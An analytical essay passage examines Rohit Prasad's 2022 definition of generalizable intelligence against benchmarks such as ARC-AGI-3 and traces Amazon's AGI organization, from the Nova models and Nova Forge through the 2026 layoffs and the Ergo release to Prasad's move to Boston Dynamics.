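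A dog is a useful check on how demanding Prasad's three attributes are, although it doesn't literally qualify because he was defining an AI agent. A dog can fetch, guard a house and find its way home. It can adapt to a new family or the loss of a leg. It also learns a good deal without deliberate teaching, such as which cupboard contains the food. Tricks take more human input. Legg and Hutter pointed out that explaining a goal to a dog is not very effective, so people reward the behavior they want, often many times. Still, a dog seems to have all three attributes, and it has them more clearly than Alexa did.

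This is awkward if GI is supposed to be close to human intelligence, because a dog would fail the OpenAI Charter's definition and score very low on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. It is less awkward if Prasad meant the attributes as a minimum, because a household assistant that learned as readily as a dog would have been a big improvement on the Alexa of 2022.

The best evidence about how well a late-2026 AI agent adapts comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and plan. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would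 help little.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, so an agent that tries everything at random does badly. Time spent reasoning between actions doesn't lower the score. People could solve all the games in testing, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had reported 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and verified a score of 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

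An agent that scores well on these games has adapted quickly to an unfamiliar environment and learned new concepts and actions without being taught. The score on the standard setup is safer for judging generalizable intelligence, because tailoring a setup to one company's models may count as human input.

The games do not test whether an agent remembers anything afterwards. Most take a person a few minutes, and the agent needs what it has learned only until the last level. An agent of this kind that can also do varied work and reliably reuse its own notes would satisfy all three attributes on any reasonable reading. Without the notes, it has the same gap as the fixed language model, although it is much better at everything else.

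### The missing threshold

GI has no threshold that a system must meet, so nobody can disprove a company's claim that its product is making progress toward it. This is convenient for Amazon, because Prasad could have presented almost any improvement to Alexa as progress. Chollet similarly complained that dictionary definitions of intelligence are of little use to researchers because they give them nothing to measure.

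Prasad's definition excludes some systems, such as Deep Blue and a thermostat with a fixed schedule. But these are easy cases, and the definition doesn't help much in deciding whether an assistant that learns a little, slowly, about a few things has generalizable intelligence.

One possible reply is that Prasad was giving engineers a direction rather than a milestone. An engineer who takes GI seriously will prefer one shared model to thirty separate ones, and will prefer a system that learns from use to one that needs new labels every month. This guidance is useful even if nobody can say when the work is finished. Morris and colleagues also thought it better to focus on the path to AGI than on a single endpoint. Legg and Hutter defended a definition without a practical test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely, although no finite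 set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

The reply is right about thresholds, but GI also lacks a formula for ranking systems. Legg and Hutter had no pass mark, yet their formula can in principle rank any two agents, and Chollet's can do the same for a given range of tasks. Suppose Amazon had two versions of Alexa, one that did 200 tasks and needed 50 examples to learn another, and one that did 100 tasks and needed only 5. Prasad's definition doesn't indicate which is closer to GI, so it gives engineers little direction when they have to choose between breadth and speed of learning.

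A scale would not remove the conflict of interest, since a company can choose a flattering one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, notes that even for Levels of AGI, the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. But a published scale would at least let outsiders check a company's progress. Amazon could have reported how many corrections Alexa needed from one customer before it learned a new action, and how often it then used that action correctly in a different setting. The figures Prasad gave measured how much Alexa did, which is easier to count than how well it learned.

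## Amazon's AGI organization, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2023, about a year after the re:MARS keynote, Prasad moved from running Alexa to leading a new central team for large language models (LLMs). *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) quotes the email from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announcing the change. Several parts of the company had built their own language models, and Jassy wanted to "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs". Prasad would report directly to Jassy. The quoted passage doesn't mention AGI, although Prasad's new title was senior vice president and head scientist for artificial general intelligence.

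By November the team was training a model codenamed Olympus (Hu, 2023, *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*). Two people familiar with the project said it had 2 trillion parameters, twice the number then reported for OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Amazon hoped to rival the top models from OpenAI and Alphabet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, already offered models from startups such as Anthropic, but Amazon believed that strong models of its own would attract more business customers.

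The team also worked on the new Alexa, and Prasad brought many of its researchers over from the old one. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025) cites an earlier Fortune investigation in which more than a dozen employees described how Amazon had lost its chance to dominate AI with Alexa. One reason was a lack of adequate data. This is awkward for Prasad's 2022 argument, because Alexa had plenty of customer interactions.

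### What Amazon meant by AGI

In September 2024, TIME's *Rohit Prasad* (2024) reported that AGI was Prasad's "north star". The magazine, not Prasad, explained the term as an AI as smart as a human. Prasad wrote to TIME that how many years it takes to reach AGI is not important and that "what matters is the journey that drives us". He described the journey as the pursuit of advanced, trusted and sustainable AI that anyone can use with minimal effort. That could describe almost any AI product, so it gives little indication of what he thought AGI was.

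AWS's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, written for its customers, describes AGI as a theoretical pursuit of systems with "autonomous self-control", some self-understanding, and the ability to learn new skills. Such a system could solve complex problems in settings its makers had not prepared it for. The ability to learn new skills resembles GI, but Prasad never listed self-control or self-understanding among GI's attributes.

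At a Seattle conference in October 2025, Prasad described a milestone on the way to AGI as AI being able to do "everything you and I can do at expert level through a computer", as quoted in Madrona's *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*. In December, at AWS's re:Invent conference, he told theCUBE (2025) that AGI is "what you and I can do with computers at an expert level", across many fields of expertise, and called this one form of AGI.

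The new definition requires "expert level" performance, which is a demanding standard, whereas GI had no performance standard. It also covers only work done on computers, while ambient intelligence was supposed to sense and act in people's homes, and it leaves out learning. These differences make it closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to Prasad's 2022 definition.

Prasad told theCUBE that this kind of AGI is "not very measurable" and that he didn't mind. He was probably too pessimistic, because researchers can collect tasks that people do on computers, have experts do them, and compare the AI's results with theirs. Prasad preferred to ask whether AI makes a person's life better or a company more profitable. These are good questions about a product, but they don't distinguish AGI from ordinary software such as a spreadsheet, which can also do both.

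The 2022 attributes reappeared as goals for research rather than as parts of the definition. At the October conference, GeekWire reported, Prasad wanted "more general intelligence systems" that could "learn a new task with minimum input", which is close to the third item on his 2022 list. In the interview with theCUBE, he listed memory, long context and self-learning as limitations of current language models. By self-learning he meant that a model improves on its own with limited input from its users. He also called "learning to learn" the most powerful thing in AI. He seems to have thought that the models his team was selling still lacked much of what he had called generalizable intelligence.

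Prasad was as wary of grand versions of AGI as he had been in 2022, when he rejected the idea of an all-capable AI. In a re:Invent interview with GeekWire, he objected to Silicon Valley's habit of portraying AGI as "some kind of a god power". He told theCUBE that he wished people would focus on "the generally intelligent, not the general intelligence", and compared this to how people become generally intelligent at school and university, then specialize efficiently at work. On this view, a generally intelligent model is a good starting point for making specialists but need not be able to do every job itself.

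Another interviewer at re:Invent, in a recording on Dailymotion, asked Prasad whether Amazon had given him the goal of AGI. Prasad replied that he wished people thought of AGI as something practical, and that his team was focusing on a generally intelligent model that customers could turn into specialists. He called himself an optimist about "practical AGI" without clearly confirming that AGI was a goal Amazon had given him.

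Prasad's official biography, which the Institute of Design at Illinois Tech posted for a talk in May 2025, links "generalizable AI" to his years at Alexa and AGI to his work on Amazon Nova, the family of foundation models that his new team built. In 2023, however, he had treated "generalized intelligence" and AGI as the same thing.

### Nova

Amazon released the first Nova models in early December 2024, more than a year after the reports about Olympus. At an event the following week, Prasad dismissed the worry that language models had stopped improving, saying, "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new dimension" (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's top AI exec says industry concerns that LLMs have 'hit a wall'*).

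His team then worked as what he called a "model factory", releasing many models quickly and choosing which abilities, such as using software tools or writing code, to prioritize in each. Nova 2 followed in December 2025 with four models: Lite for everyday work, Pro for more complex tasks, Sonic, which replied to speech with speech, and Omni, which could also produce images. By then, according to Jassy, Prasad's organization had produced twelve foundation models, and tens of thousands of companies were using them.

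GeekWire wrote in December 2025 that Amazon's Nova models were competitive on industry benchmarks but that people still generally saw the company as a "fast follower" in generative AI, behind OpenAI, Google and others. Amazon's own choices are stronger evidence than this reporter's summary. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Goldman reported that Anthropic's model Claude was answering some of the queries to Alexa+, the rebuilt assistant. If Nova had been clearly better for Alexa, Amazon would have had little reason to use a competitor's model there. Prasad said that no single model does everything really well, and that performance in real use matters more than public benchmarks.

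Prasad planned to improve the next models by using Amazon's internal applications as "reinforcement learning gyms". In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to success. An internal application can serve as a gym because the model can attempt real work in it and get feedback on whether the work succeeded. Prasad believed this was the fastest way for a model to learn.

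Prasad had made much the same argument for Alexa, with the customer's home in place of Amazon's offices and warehouses. The new version is stronger because Amazon's businesses, which range from retail to chip design, contain far more varied tasks than a household does, and the feedback can be clearer. In software, for example, a test can often show whether a change worked. But other large companies also have plenty of internal software, so it is less clear that Amazon had any special advantage.

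In December 2025, Prasad promoted Nova Forge more than any other service. It lets companies train their own versions of Nova. Developers usually train a language model in stages, from pretraining on huge amounts of text to post-training on particular tasks. Nova Forge gives customers checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from each stage, and customers can resume training from any of them using their own data mixed with data Amazon has selected. The mixing is needed because a model that trains only on new material tends to lose its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The Alexa Teacher Model's developers had added public text to their Alexa data for the same reason.

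Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Booking.com, Sony and Reddit among the early customers. According to Prasad, Reddit had been moderating content with several specialized models and used Forge to build a single model that understood the whole task. This supports his 2022 view of special-purpose modules.

Forge is less impressive as an example of learning with little human input, because the customer has to supply the data, decide how much of each kind to use, and evaluate the result. The customer may also have to repeat some of this work when Amazon releases a new model. Prasad said that three of the four training stages carry over easily, but that reinforcement learning from customers' feedback is harder to transfer. The feedback is about the old model's behavior, and a new model may behave differently.

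Prasad told theCUBE that success would be a 16-year-old using Forge to build "this next magical application". An interviewer on Dailymotion mentioned having seen a price of $100,000 a year. Prasad did not dispute the figure and called it "minuscule" compared with the value.

### The AGI Lab

In the summer of 2024, Amazon hired several leaders of Adept, a startup that developed AI agents, and paid to license some of its technology. That December, it opened a research lab in San Francisco built around several dozen former Adept employees. Adept's chief executive, David Luan, ran the lab. He had helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to Heath's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*.

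Amazon said that the first task of its Amazon AGI SF Lab would be to develop the abilities needed for "useful AI agents that can take actions in the digital and physical worlds". One result was Nova Act, a model and service for building agents that operate a web browser, for instance to fill in forms or test a website. Prasad considered this a step toward AGI. If AGI means doing on a computer whatever an expert can do, an agent that can use a browser is an obvious place to start, because people do so much of their work in browsers.

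Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at the lab, called its aim "useful general intelligence," which sounds even more modest. In *Useful General Intelligence*, Perszyk (2025) argued that such intelligence should add to human judgment and agency rather than reproduce or replace human intelligence. In her demonstration, Nova Act gathered apartment listings and looked up the commuting time from each. She also expected useful products to generate data about how people work with agents, which would improve the products. Prasad had hoped for the same cycle with Alexa. It is hard to say how well the cycle worked at the lab, which lasted only about a year and a half.

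### The memo of December 2025

On December 17, 2025, two weeks after the launch of Nova 2, Jassy told employees in a memo, which Amazon published, that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a cloud executive with 27 years at the company, in charge of a new organization that combined AI models, chip design and quantum computing. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher whom Amazon had hired from the startup Covariant in 2024, took over the research team that builds the base model.

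Jassy described the group that DeSantis would inherit as "the team we've called 'AGI'". He was probably explaining an internal name to readers who might not know it. The quotation marks and the tense could also suggest that he was distancing Amazon from the name, but he also wrote that Abbeel's team was "in AGI", without quotation marks around the term, and credited Prasad with leading "our AGI organization".

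He said he was reorganizing because Amazon could gain by designing its models, chips and cloud software together, and he wanted DeSantis to concentrate on this. He did not say in the memo whether Amazon was closer to AGI or further from it. He praised Prasad's models for their price-performance and the number of companies using them, standards one would expect for a cloud product. Prasad had given GeekWire no hint at re:Invent that he was about to leave.

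### The cuts of July 2026

Luan left earlier in 2026, as did more than a dozen people who had come from Adept. On July 22, Amazon confirmed layoffs in the AGI organization but did not disclose how many people had lost their jobs. In *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026), a spokesperson still referred to "our AGI organization" and said that large AI models remained "one of the most important things we're working on" and that Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers".

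The explanation doesn't identify which initiatives mattered less, but the affected teams give some indication. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* cites posts by employees in model customization, post-training and data services. Seven months earlier, Prasad had presented customization as the great advantage of Nova Forge.

That same week, Amazon confirmed it was closing the AGI Lab's San Francisco site. GeekWire reported that the lab had about 80 people at its peak, that Nova Act would remain available, and that frontier model research would continue under Abbeel.

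A few days later, Business Insider, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). These included Premier, the video generator Reel, the image generator Canvas, and Omni, which had been on the market for less than eight months. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) says Amazon would keep supporting the models for existing customers but no longer prioritize them. Some employees called this "keep the lights on" mode.

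Constantin calls this a retreat. It was a retreat in business terms, but less clearly one from AGI in Prasad's sense. Reel and Canvas each produced one kind of output, and closing them did not set back the development of a system that can do expert work on a computer. Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research, which was building a single large model. Building one model for many kinds of work is arguably closer to what Prasad described in 2022 than producing a dozen models. The loss of the lab is harder to explain this way, because the lab had worked on the kind of computer-using agent that Prasad considered a step toward AGI.

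### Ergo

Frontier Model Research released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on December 1, 2026. Amazon designed it for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks. Its weights are open, so customers can download it, run it on their own hardware and modify it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, so combining models and chips under DeSantis had at least one visible result.

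*Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares the model with seven other open-weights models and several closed ones. The table gives some of the scores. The AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard, and Amazon itself ran the other tests in the table.

| Test | Ergo | Best other open-weights model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 76.4 (Fable 5.2) |
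| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 90.8 (Opus 5.5) |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's internal coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test) | 20.5 | 13.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |

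Ergo is a strong open-weights model for coding, but it looks weaker in other areas. It came sixth of the eight open-weights models on GDPval-AA, although the scores near the top were close together. It was far behind the best closed models on science and very long tasks. Amazon didn't compare Ergo with any of the Nova models, so the scores don't show how much it improved on Prasad's work. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

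Amazon also promoted Ergo's speed and price. On the AI SWE test, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In one demonstration, it sorted a weekend's customer emails from a single prompt, with "no human input". The phrase recalls Prasad's definition of GI, but here it means only that nobody helped the model while it worked, not that it learned anything new.

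Amazon called Ergo "an agentic reasoning model built for real-world work" and credited it to Frontier Model Research, a team that was part of the AGI organization in 2025. Amazon was still using the AGI name in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the larger organization has kept that name.

### Prasad at Boston Dynamics

In April 2026, after Prasad had left Amazon, the conference Imagination in Action listed him as a speaker in a session called "The Road to General Intelligence". On October 7 he became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, Hyundai Motor Group's robot maker. He succeeded Robert Playter, who had stepped down in February.

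KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* reports the company's statement that he would bring experience in "turning physical AI breakthroughs into commercial success". That description is slightly odd, since he spent most of his career on speech and language, but the move fits his views. In 2019 he thought assistants would need to see and explore the world to become really smart. In December 2025 he told theCUBE that AI's progress in the digital world would eventually extend to the physical one through robotics, though "we are still early in that".

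Hyundai aims to build a factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, when it plans to start using them across all its manufacturing sites. Factories differ in layout, parts and routines, so a robot that engineers had to retrain for each one would be expensive to deploy. Prasad therefore again has a commercial reason to care about quick adaptation.
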